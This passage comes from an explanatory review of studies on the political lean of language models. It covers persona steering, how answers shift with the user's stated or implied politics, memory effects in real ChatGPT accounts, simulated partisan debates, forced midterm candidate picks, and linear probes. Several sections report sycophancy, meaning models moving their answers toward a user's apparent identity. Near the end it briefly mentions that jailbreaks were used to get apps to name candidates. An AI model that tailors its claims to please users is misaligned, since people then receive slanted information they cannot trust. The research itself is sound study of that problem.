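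The models almost never refused to play the part. A search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the written answers to the social statements. In one example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The test counts that answer as libertarian, but a committed authoritarian socialist could easily give it. Some of the apparent failure may therefore come from how the test defines "authoritarian". Neither study compared the models with people who hold these combinations of views, so it is unclear whether the models produce those combinations too rarely.

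### Personas that barely mention politics

In ordinary use, a persona is usually a role, such as historian or chief financial officer, and seldom spells out political views. Such roles can still carry political associations.

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven openly available models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 synthetic characters. Most characters were described in a sentence or less, for example as a national athletics coach from Sri Lanka. The researchers divided the compass into small regions and measured how much of it each model's characters reached. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered between 14% and 35% of the compass, and the three with 70 billion or more covered between 37% and 49%. With every model, most characters still landed in the left-libertarian quarter.

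When Bernardelle and colleagues grouped the characters by theme, those connected with business tended to fall to the right of the model's average and those connected with history to the left. The differences were concentrated in a few statements, including ones about regulating corporations and selling drinking water. This resembles the earlier example of the forum commenter who runs a haulage firm, where one fact about a person's work changed the likely answer on tax. But the study can't isolate the effect of a job title, because some descriptions contain more than an occupation. For example, one character is a community organisation fighting the privatisation of water.

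The researchers then added the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to every description. The table shows the average change in score for four of the models, on axes that run from −10 to +10. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards authoritarian answers.

| Model | Left-libertarian label: economic, social | Right-authoritarian label: economic, social |
|---|---|---|
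| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.83, −0.40 | +1.59, +1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74, −0.95 | +4.52, +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02, −1.90 | +4.67, +7.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.77, −2.35 | +5.55, +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. The left-libertarian label moved them less in most cases, and it moved three of the four small models to the economic right. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the left-libertarian label produced a larger rightward shift than the right-authoritarian one. The small models may have responded to the word "libertarian", which in American usage often implies support for free markets.

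These figures measure shifts from a left-libertarian starting point, so they exaggerate the difference between the two directions. It is hard to say by how much, because a short label like "left-libertarian" doesn't specify how far left the character should score. A description of the character's positions makes the target clearer.

Professional roles also affected answers about the environment. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave models 17 questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes and scored their answers on two scales from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern and one for beliefs. They then assigned three of the models six roles, including a chief financial officer, a campaigner for environmental and social justice, and an economically liberal politician. On average, the roles shifted scores by 2.0 points for Grok 4.1 Fast, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet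 4.6 and 1.3 for GPT-5.2. The campaigner role raised the scores of all three models, and the politician role tended to lower them.

Kunkel and colleagues used two starting points, a prompt with no role and one that assigned the common role of "helpful assistant". On the assistant reading, the default assistant is already answering when the prompt names no role, so naming it should change very little. If "helpful assistant" moved the answers as much as "chief financial officer" did, it would be wrong to treat the score without a role as the assistant's own. The averages above cover the professional roles, so they do not test this prediction. The closest evidence is DeepSeek's 4-point shift under the long non-political persona, which suggests that a role with no political content makes little difference, at least for that model.

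### Why some attempts at steering fail

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. For *Political Plasticity* (2026), Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, then told models in the system prompt to answer from a left-wing or right-wing position. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1, changed few of their answers. Adding to the prompt the left-wing or right-wing position on nine topics, such as immigration and gun control, made little further difference. The clear exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and, surprisingly, Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models in the study.

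Worked examples had a stronger effect. The researchers put four political questions in the user's message, each with the answer a left-winger or right-winger would give, then asked the test question. Answers on economic freedom now shifted substantially, and the shift grew with more examples.

That result became less convincing when Bianchi and colleagues reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant opposing a freedom rather than supporting it. A model that had adopted a political position should have switched its answers to match, but most of the models shifted the wrong way. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar questionnaires in training. Alternatively, the examples may mainly have made the models more likely to say "yes", which would look like a move towards freedom on the original questions and away from it on the reversed ones.

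Mixing both kinds of question removes this effect. In a final experiment with mixed questions, nine worked examples and six languages, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano still moved on both axes in every language. Most of the other models moved little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved at all in English. In the study by Bernardelle and colleagues, however, adding "right-authoritarian" to a character's description moved Llama 3.3 70B by 5.2 points on the economic axis and 6.9 on the social one. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that steerability depends on the model and on the form of the instruction, such as whether it names a character or leaves the model to infer one from worked examples.

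Debevc and colleagues compared short ideological labels with descriptions several sentences long that explained the character's principles. The longer descriptions usually pushed larger models' scores further from the baseline, especially on the economic axis, but made no difference for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.7 without a persona, −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire, so the two personas were nearly three quarters of the scale apart.

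This helps explain some older results. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that the opinions of models trained on human ratings were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. According to Bućan and colleagues, they also found that prompting the models to represent other demographic groups did surprisingly little to correct this. The models Santurkar's team tested were much older, and a demographic label gives less information about a person's politics than 200 words on what that person believes. Her team also applied a stricter standard, because a model can move a long way when told to answer as a member of some group and still imitate that group's opinions poorly.

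Faulborn and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models they tested, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, stayed left of centre under ten different introductions. These introductions changed how the question was put, but none assigned a character with other views, so the results are not really evidence that persona instructions have little effect. The models might have moved much further if asked to answer as conservatives.

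### What does obedience show?

A model's willingness to argue for any position doesn't show that it has none of its own. Similarly, a lifelong socialist hired to play a banker could accurately fill in a political questionnaire as the banker would. The answers would reflect the actor's knowledge of bankers rather than the actor's own politics.

Suppose that a model with political views of its own would follow a persona instruction 95% of the time, and a model without them 98% of the time. Compliance would then multiply the odds that a model has views by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, which leaves them almost unchanged. A refusal would be more informative, multiplying the odds by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. But models also refuse or fail for other reasons, including safety training and a poor grasp of the character.

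Instructions can move the large models in these studies to the far right of a questionnaire, so their left-of-centre lean is a default that can be overridden, not a limit on what they can write. Bućan and colleagues therefore consider gaps in a model's range more serious than a skewed baseline. Anyone who controls the system prompt can shift the baseline, but they expect that filling a gap would take retraining or changes inside the network. Their argument is persuasive only where the model causes the gap, and the questionnaires may partly explain the missing combinations.

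Extreme personas may reveal especially little about the model. Bućan and colleagues measured how far each persona shifted each of the 70 answers and compared the pattern of shifts across models. The average correlation between two models was between 0.34 and 0.46 for the mildest personas and between 0.66 and 0.81 for the most extreme. The researchers can't say whether the closer agreement comes from similar training data, similar post-training or skill at following instructions. But a long, uncompromising description leaves little doubt about how the character would answer, so any competent reader would give much the same answers and the score would mostly describe the persona.

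Choosing between the three readings requires comparing personas with the real people they imitate. Bućan and colleagues instead used the ends of each axis as their targets, where few real conservatives or socialists would score. A model could fall 10 points short of the right-hand end because it carries a leftward lean into the role, or because it accurately imitates people who are less extreme than the scale allows.

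The comparison with an actor also has a limit. An actor who leaves the stage is a particular person whose opinions we can ask about, but an instruction-tuned model without a persona instruction still answers as a character, the default assistant.

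## Do models answer according to who seems to be asking?

A user can tell a model about their own politics without assigning it a persona. When the user claims to be a conservative Republican, the answers of several large models shift far to the right, usually past the centre. It is less clear that the models' usual left-of-centre answers are a response to an imagined left-wing user. In real ChatGPT accounts, the user's politics seem to make only a small difference to the answers.

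### "I am" and "You are"

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, compared the two kinds of prompt. They took 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire, and scored how well six models' answers matched each party's official positions. They then repeated the test with prompts that gave a few personal details about a leading politician from each party and introduced that politician either as the user ("I am Friedrich Merz") or as the character to play ("You are Friedrich Merz").

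The researchers expected a "You are" prompt to replace a model's usual positions and an "I am" prompt only to shift them. The two prompts had about the same effect on GPT-3.5. The table shows how well the model's answers matched the party of the politician in the prompt.

| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
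| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| CDU-CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |

The average rise was 8.9 percentage points with "I am" prompts and 8.6 with "You are" prompts. Neither prompt replaced the model's usual positions. Even when told to be Alice Weidel of the AfD, GPT-3.5 agreed more with the CDU-CSU (63.8%) than with the AfD.

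Researchers disagree about whether to call such shifts sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reject the term in the published version of *GermanPartiesQA*, because it implies flattery and a questionnaire can't show that a model is trying to please anyone. They prefer "persona-based steerability", a shift towards the documented positions of whichever person the prompt names. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) adds that none of the studies it reviewed had measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers, and suggests "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for such results.

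Defining sycophancy purely by behaviour avoids the objection about motives. But the two prompts had the same effect, which raises a harder problem. A model that is told "I am Friedrich Merz" and must answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" could reasonably answer on Merz's behalf. The prompt would then have changed the model's persona, and the result would not show how the assistant treats its users.

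### A conservative asker moves the score

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested the effect of the asker's apparent politics on a much larger scale. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 three instruments: the Political Compass Test, a 25-item typology quiz from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a long-running opinion survey. They collected 30,990 answers in all. For the Political Compass, the quiz and the 500 panel questions that most divide the parties, they also used versions that differed only by an added sentence about the asker. The sentence was either "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" in place of "conservative Republican".

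For the panel questions, they compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans, using the Wasserstein distance. Roughly, this measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. For $k$ evenly spaced options, let $F_j$ be the share of the model's answers that fall in the first $j$ options, and $G_j$ the same share for a party's voters. Then

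$$W=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\lvert F_j-G_j\rvert .$$

Suppose a question has four options, ordered from left to right. Among Democrats, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% choose each option in turn, and among Republicans, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% do. A model that picks the second option is 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.40 from the Republicans. If it picks the third, the distances are 0.45 and 0.27. Picking the next option over can therefore change which party the model is closer to.

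The table shows the share of the 500 divisive questions on which each model was closer to Democrats.

| Asker | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was conservative, all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass, scored from −2 to +2, GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at −0.50.

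Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one. The rightward shift was clearly larger, but the figure of eight is unreliable. They measured leftward movement by whether a model got closer to Democrats, and in the example above, a model that moves from the second option to the first gets no closer (the distance stays at 0.25). When they averaged four runs, the mean leftward shift was zero to three decimal places, which makes the ratio meaningless. Measured by shares of questions, the asymmetry is smaller, with shifts of 10 to 17 percentage points to the left and 28 to 62 to the right. As with persona instructions, a model that starts on the left has more room to move right.

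The conservative sentence is also ambiguous in the same way as "I am Friedrich Merz", since a model could read it as a request for the view a conservative Republican would give. The best evidence against that explanation comes from a subtler version, in which the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, "studying policy attitudes". This claim is hard to mistake for a request to play a role, and it still moved answers to the right, though less than the explicit label did. Naming the progressive Center for American Progress had little effect.

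### Is the baseline lean a response to an imagined asker?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the usual left-leaning score may result in substantial part from models adapting their answers to the person they infer is asking. To test this, they used the 30 most divisive panel questions, asking the models first which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" and then for their own answer. When the asker's identity was not stated, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unnamed asker mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst.

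But a model's guess about the asker may just reflect its own answer. People who have to guess what a stranger thinks often start from their own opinion, and a model's tendency towards one option could affect both replies in the same way. The drop to 19% doesn't rule this out, because the conservative label also changed the models' own answers. The models also rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Someone that close to the middle seems unlikely to want the Democratic answer three quarters of the time, as the models guessed.

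The existing data could help settle this, because each reply contains both the model's own answer and its guess about which answer the asker wanted. The researchers could look only at questions where the model gave the Republican answer. If it still guessed that the asker wanted the Democratic answer, it was not merely repeating its own.

Their other main argument is that the models with the strongest left lean at baseline moved furthest right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign of accommodation, since a model with a firm ideology should resist. However, the baseline enters both quantities. Let $b$ be a model's baseline score and $r$ its score with a conservative asker, with higher numbers further right. Its left lean is $-b$ and its rightward shift is $r-b$, so

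$$\mathrm{Cov}(-b,\;r-b)=\mathrm{Var}(b)-\mathrm{Cov}(b,r).$$

If $r$ had nothing to do with $b$ and varied as much as $b$ between models, the correlation would still be $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. If every model followed the conservative label perfectly and ended at the same score, the correlation would be 1. The result therefore can't distinguish accommodation from following an instruction. Also, with only six models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

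Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI, without stating their politics, changed the share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than five points for any model. We would expect this if the models had already assumed an academic was asking, but also if their baseline answers don't depend much on the asker.

On the 30 most divisive questions, a conservative Republican asker increased the models' average distance from Democrats by 0.47. An "ordinary American" and a retiree each increased it by about 0.03, and a student doing civics homework made essentially no difference. If most of the baseline lean came from models assuming that a left-wing academic was asking, specifying a retiree instead should have had a much larger effect. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since the ordinary American moved it by 0.14, about a fifth of its shift for a conservative.

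The models might predict that retirees also want left-wing answers, and the researchers did not ask the models about this. But the simplest explanation of these results is that a model leans left by default and departs from that when the user gives a political signal.

### Telling the user apart from the persona

Researchers can test whether a model confuses the user with its own role by specifying both at once. Fu, Meng and colleagues did this in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026), and also separated users' identities from their stated opinions. They wrote 450 short news scenarios with evidence for both sides of a policy dispute and asked 13 instruction-tuned models to comment. In some versions, the system prompt described the user as a member of one of nine political groups defined by Pew, such as "Committed Conservatives". In others, the user gave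 a first-person opinion with no hint of identity. Three language models, two of them also among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the user's group when told what that group was, even though the user had expressed no view. But the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. The table shows the gap between each of three models' scores with right-leaning and left-leaning users.

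| Model | User's identity only | User's opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it moved away from the user's stated opinion, perhaps because it was supplying arguments the user had left out. A test in which users only stated their opinions would have rated Kimi as resistant to sycophancy, even though it had the largest response to identity. In one case, a user from the Committed Conservatives argued for a left-wing position, and Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right. The group's usual views apparently affected its answer more than what this user had just said.

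Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a left, centre or right persona of their own and repeated the test. The persona accounted for between 11% and 25% of the variance in the comments' scores. But having a persona accounted for at most 1.3% of the variance in how far a user moved the model, and the interactions between persona and user were also small. The persona changed the models' starting positions, and the user still moved them by about as much as before, so these models did not treat the user's identity as just another description of themselves.

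Sycophancy did not weaken when the model played somebody other than the default assistant, as it should have if it belonged only to that character. This suggests that it is either part of how the model predicts conversations in general or a habit that post-training has spread across the model's roles.

The set-up may exaggerate the effect of identity, because the system prompt told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with the background described. A human speechwriter with those instructions would probably tailor the text too. The automated scores are also imprecise. When people rated 100 of the comments written for users with both an identity and an opinion, their ratings correlated with the automated scores at only 0.63.

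### Politics in the user's choice of words

People asking a question are more likely to reveal their party through their wording, such as "illegal immigrants" rather than "undocumented migrants", than to state it. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, call a model's tendency to shift towards the position such signals suggest "ideological mimicry". They tested ten models, three of them closed (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia.

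Replacing one side's vocabulary with the other's moved the average answer by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven openly available models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect, 1.14 points. A question about immigration, for example, could assume that it puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to growth. Some of the larger effect may not be mimicry, because the two assumptions are different claims and a model can agree with both.

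The researchers also put a short user biography before neutral survey questions. Answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had only small effects, so the models were not inferring much about the user's politics from demographics alone. The study omits Gemini from this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts, and its failures to answer were more common when the user was conservative.

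These results make the earlier tests of question wording harder to interpret. Replacing "opinion" with "view" tests the format, but replacing "undocumented" with "illegal" also changes what the prompt implies about its author. If a model's score moves after the second kind of change, the model may be responding to an inference about the asker, which a purely mechanical explanation of prompt sensitivity would leave out.

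The asymmetry was reversed here. Compared with neutral survey questions, liberal vocabulary and assumptions moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and conservative ones by only 0.23. The larger rightward shift that Törnberg and Schimmel found therefore does not hold in general.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test which stage of training produces the behaviour. They cite Wei and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning and larger model size both increased sycophancy, including on political questions where the prompt said the user was liberal or conservative. They also cite evidence from Perez and colleagues that training on human ratings can make sycophancy worse. Text prediction alone could produce some agreement with the user, but post-training seems to add to it.

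### What happens in real accounts

ChatGPT's memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next, so it can adapt to users who don't describe themselves in the current one. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this with three new accounts. They gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the Democratic user. The test shows that political opinions can carry over, but it included too few accounts and questions to show how often they do.

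*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a much more realistic test by researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that sent the same questions through their own accounts, covering the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. The researchers collected each participant's party and opinions separately and never passed them to ChatGPT, so any information it had about a participant's politics had to come from the account.

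The extension sent every question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so some of the difference between an answer with memory and one without it is chance. Comparing the two answers without memory shows how large that chance difference is. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), without knowing whether memory had been on.

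Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

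The laboratory effect also appears in real accounts, in the same direction but much smaller. GPT-5's shift on the Political Compass covered more than a third of the scale, while the shift in the Princeton audit covered between 1% and 2%. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but we should expect a gap because most of the Princeton questions asked for information rather than agreement with a slogan, and an account's history may contain little about politics. The largest laboratory effects also came from naming a party in the question itself, which nobody in the audit did.

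The true effect of the user's identity could also be somewhat larger than the audit suggests. CITP notes that even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location, so both sets of answers may have been adapted to the user. But some of the shift may be harmless tailoring. For example, an answer about tariffs that focuses on farm exports because the user runs a farm could seem slanted without being an attempt to agree with anyone. The figures are preliminary, and the researchers say they may change.

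### People also adapt to their audience

A model whose score depends on who is asking may still hold a political view. Survey researchers have known for decades that respondents answer differently depending on who interviews them, and psychologists have shown that speakers adjust a message to the listener's attitudes. Törnberg and Schimmel draw this comparison. People can adjust what they say without changing their views, as when a socialist avoids talking about taxes with a conservative father-in-law.

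We would say so because the socialist's views persist elsewhere, such as in how they vote and what they say to friends. It would be harder to describe a respondent who sided with Democrats on three quarters of divisive questions, but with Republicans on 85% of them once the interviewer mentioned being a Republican. We would want to know what that person did when there was nobody to please. Holding a model to the same standard requires tests of belief that go beyond a questionnaire, but researchers can at least check whether some preference persists while the model adapts to its users.

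Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues ran nearly 150,000 controlled debates for *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (November 2026). In each debate, a simulated user argued with one of four Qwen and Llama models for five turns. They separated the user's politics from the position the user was defending. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state.

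By the last turn, the models had accepted 37% of arguments for conservative positions from left-wing users and 11% from users on the radical right. For progressive positions, the figures were 80% and 46%. If the models had only been accommodating the speaker, they should have accepted both groups' arguments about equally often. After adjusting for other differences, left-wing users had an advantage of 13.6 percentage points over ordinary right-wing users.

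The left-wing advantage also persisted when two users with opposing views took part in the same conversation, so that a model couldn't agree with both. In reconstructions of real debates from the website Debate.org, the models preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing one in 33%. The site's human voters had divided their wins much more evenly, so better arguments on the left might explain only part of the gap.

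These models therefore both adapted to users and had a political preference. Repeated pressure made them more willing to accept almost anyone's arguments, but they still favored left-wing users. Further training could change this preference. When Elbouanani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on political articles from Wikipedia, left-wing users had an advantage of 13.1 points over right-wing ones. The advantage disappeared when they instead used articles on the same subjects from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok.

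## What stays the same when the persona changes?

If a political lean belongs to the model, it should show up in every character the model plays. Researchers have looked for it in what the characters write and, more recently, inside the network while it plays them. The model's default lean affects other characters, but mostly in older or smaller models and in characters that the prompt barely describes.

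### Simulated partisans who drift

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had language models debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They used the model to write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, with opposed positions on all four topics. In the main debates, which used a version of GPT-3.5, a Republican and a Democrat argued with a "default" character, which was told only that it was an American. The characters rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after every round. The ratings stayed out of the transcript, so no character could react to them.

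The default character's ratings barely changed, and the partisans' ratings moved towards those of the default character. On three of the topics the default character sided with the Democrat, and the Republican gave up much of its position. On illegal immigration the default character took no clear side, and the partisans converged on the middle. The partisans drifted in the same way when the default character was absent.

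Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they debated each other, so compromise with an opponent can't be the whole explanation. Real partisans tend to do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which Labour and Conservative supporters in England discussed government policy in groups, and the groups drawn from a single party became more polarised.

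Pairs of Democrats also drifted towards the default. That looks more like leakage, where the default's views influence every role, than a leftward lean in every role, which should have moved Democrats further left. However, a Democrat who starts near 10 on a ten-point scale has little room to move except down. The drift was also gradual, and the life story may have had less influence as it became a smaller share of the growing transcript. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that simulated attitudes also shift through interaction in like-minded groups, as people's do.

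Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default directly. They asked a Republican character played by Mistral 7B 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral further on those answers. When they reran the debates with the original life stories, all three characters had shifted toward Republican views, rating climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic character's answers had the opposite effect.

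This is some of the best evidence that a model can hold political positions of its own. If the training had only changed the model's default persona, the Democrat's life story should have kept the Democrat's answers from shifting. But Taubenfeld and colleagues trained the model only on one party's opinions, so ordinary post-training may not have the same effect.

### Characters with an unexpected opinion

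In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave characters an opinion unusual for people like them, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. They used Pew survey data to decide which opinions were unusual. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several based on Llama 2, wrote statements in each character's voice, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite.

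For political characters, 92.5% of statements supported the assigned opinion when it was typical of the character's politics and 75.9% when it was unusual. The models sometimes wrote the stereotypical view instead, even though the prompt specified the other one. People with politically unusual opinions are not rare, since 44.5% of Americans in Pew's data who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

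A stereotype attached to the character's label persisted here, pulling liberal characters to the left and conservative ones to the right. This resembles the trouble newer models had with left-wing traditionalists, and it isn't evidence that the model itself has a political lean.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model was better at writing for characters who took the same side of an issue as the model did in a survey. It was, but only 51.5% of the time, barely more than chance. The survey answers explained less than 2% of the variation in how well models could be steered. If the default lean had strongly affected these roles, the survey answers should have been better predictors, though most models were already so good at political opinions that there wasn't much variation to predict.

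In one result, however, models trained on human ratings were more steerable than models trained only on example replies, and the gap was larger for opinions associated with liberals than for those associated with conservatives.

Newer models allow a rough estimate of how much of the default carries over. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing persona ought to score $-T$ and $+T$. Let the model carry a lean $\delta$ into every role, and let leakage pull each persona a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the baseline $b$. Then

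$$S_{\text{left}}=-(1-\lambda)T+\lambda b+\delta,\qquad S_{\text{right}}=(1-\lambda)T+\lambda b+\delta,$$

and the average of the two scores is $\lambda b+\delta$. For Gemma 3 12B in the tests by Debevc and colleagues, the Marxist (−7.4) and the supporter of laissez-faire (+6.9) average −0.25 on the economic axis, so only about a tenth of the baseline lean of −2.7 seems to have survived in them.

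This estimate assumes that real Marxists and real supporters of laissez-faire would score equally far from the centre, which nobody has checked. Scores can also saturate near the ends of a scale, which would hide a lean. Both descriptions were also explicit about economics. When Bernardelle and colleagues used brief, mostly non-political descriptions, most characters still landed in the left-libertarian quarter. The model seems to use its default positions on whatever the description leaves open.

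### Forced to name a candidate

A model's political lean might also depend on the software around it. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge.

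Convovo asked about each of 479 races three times, using the companies' developer interfaces with web search switched on. The counts below are based on Convovo's public data as reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site.

| Model | Democrat | Republican | Other | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,082 | 29 | 13 | 313 |
| Grok 4.7 | 86 | 952 | 24 | 375 |

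When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok the Republican 92% of the time. As shares of all 1,437 answers, including refusals, the figures are 75% and 66%.

The models often picked against the local voters. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. A model that inferred the asker's politics from the district and adjusted its pick to match should have favored the dominant party, so this kind of sycophancy doesn't explain the split.

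To find out what web search contributed, Parikh switched it off for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, chose the Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. 林 reports that in a later run without search over all 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights", meaning it comes from training, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and reads.

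The conclusion about GPT is well supported, since its preference for Democrats persisted without web pages. The conclusion about Grok is weaker, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has a lean, and three picks are too few to establish much. As 林 points out, the questions without search also included information about the candidates that the original question had left out. Either that information or the lack of search could have caused the refusals.

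The model also affects what a search returns, because it writes its own queries. Grok tended to search for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and GPT for healthcare and abortion. Parikh suspects that both searched for material that supported a lean they already had. If so, Grok's lean must come from somewhere other than the pages it found. It could come from training, or from about 1,240 tokens of extra input that accompanied every Grok request and the researchers could neither read nor remove.

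Other evidence about Grok is hard to reconcile with a simple right-wing lean. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study of models released by late summer 2025, in which Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing of any model's. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok relied heavily on the *New York Times*. But in Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. Grok may have changed since 2025, and its searches may return different pages when it is told to vote than when it is asked an ordinary question about a race.

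OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, which does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse the same question, and CITP found that ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate in real accounts. That is a good reason not to infer that ChatGPT tells voters to choose Democrats, but it doesn't explain why GPT chose Democrats so consistently when it did answer. Parikh later used simple jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) to make the apps name candidates, and their picks largely matched the earlier ones. But a jailbreak can bring out a different character, so the match is weaker evidence about the default assistant than it first appears.

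Convovo did not vary the persona, so even a political lean that comes entirely from training could belong to the model or only to its default assistant persona. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by putting the same question to characters with no stated party, such as a nurse and a farmer, and comparing their choices with those of real nurses and farmers.

### How researchers read politics inside a network

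A model might represent one political position while writing in support of another, as an actor can. Questionnaires can't detect this, so researchers examine the model's activations. A common tool is the linear probe. To build one for ideology, a researcher collects texts by known liberals and conservatives, labels them −1 and +1, runs the model on each text and records the activations $h$. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

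$$\hat y=w\cdot h+b$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. The last step is to try the formula on texts that played no part in the fitting. If it predicts their labels well, the activations contain information about ideology in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

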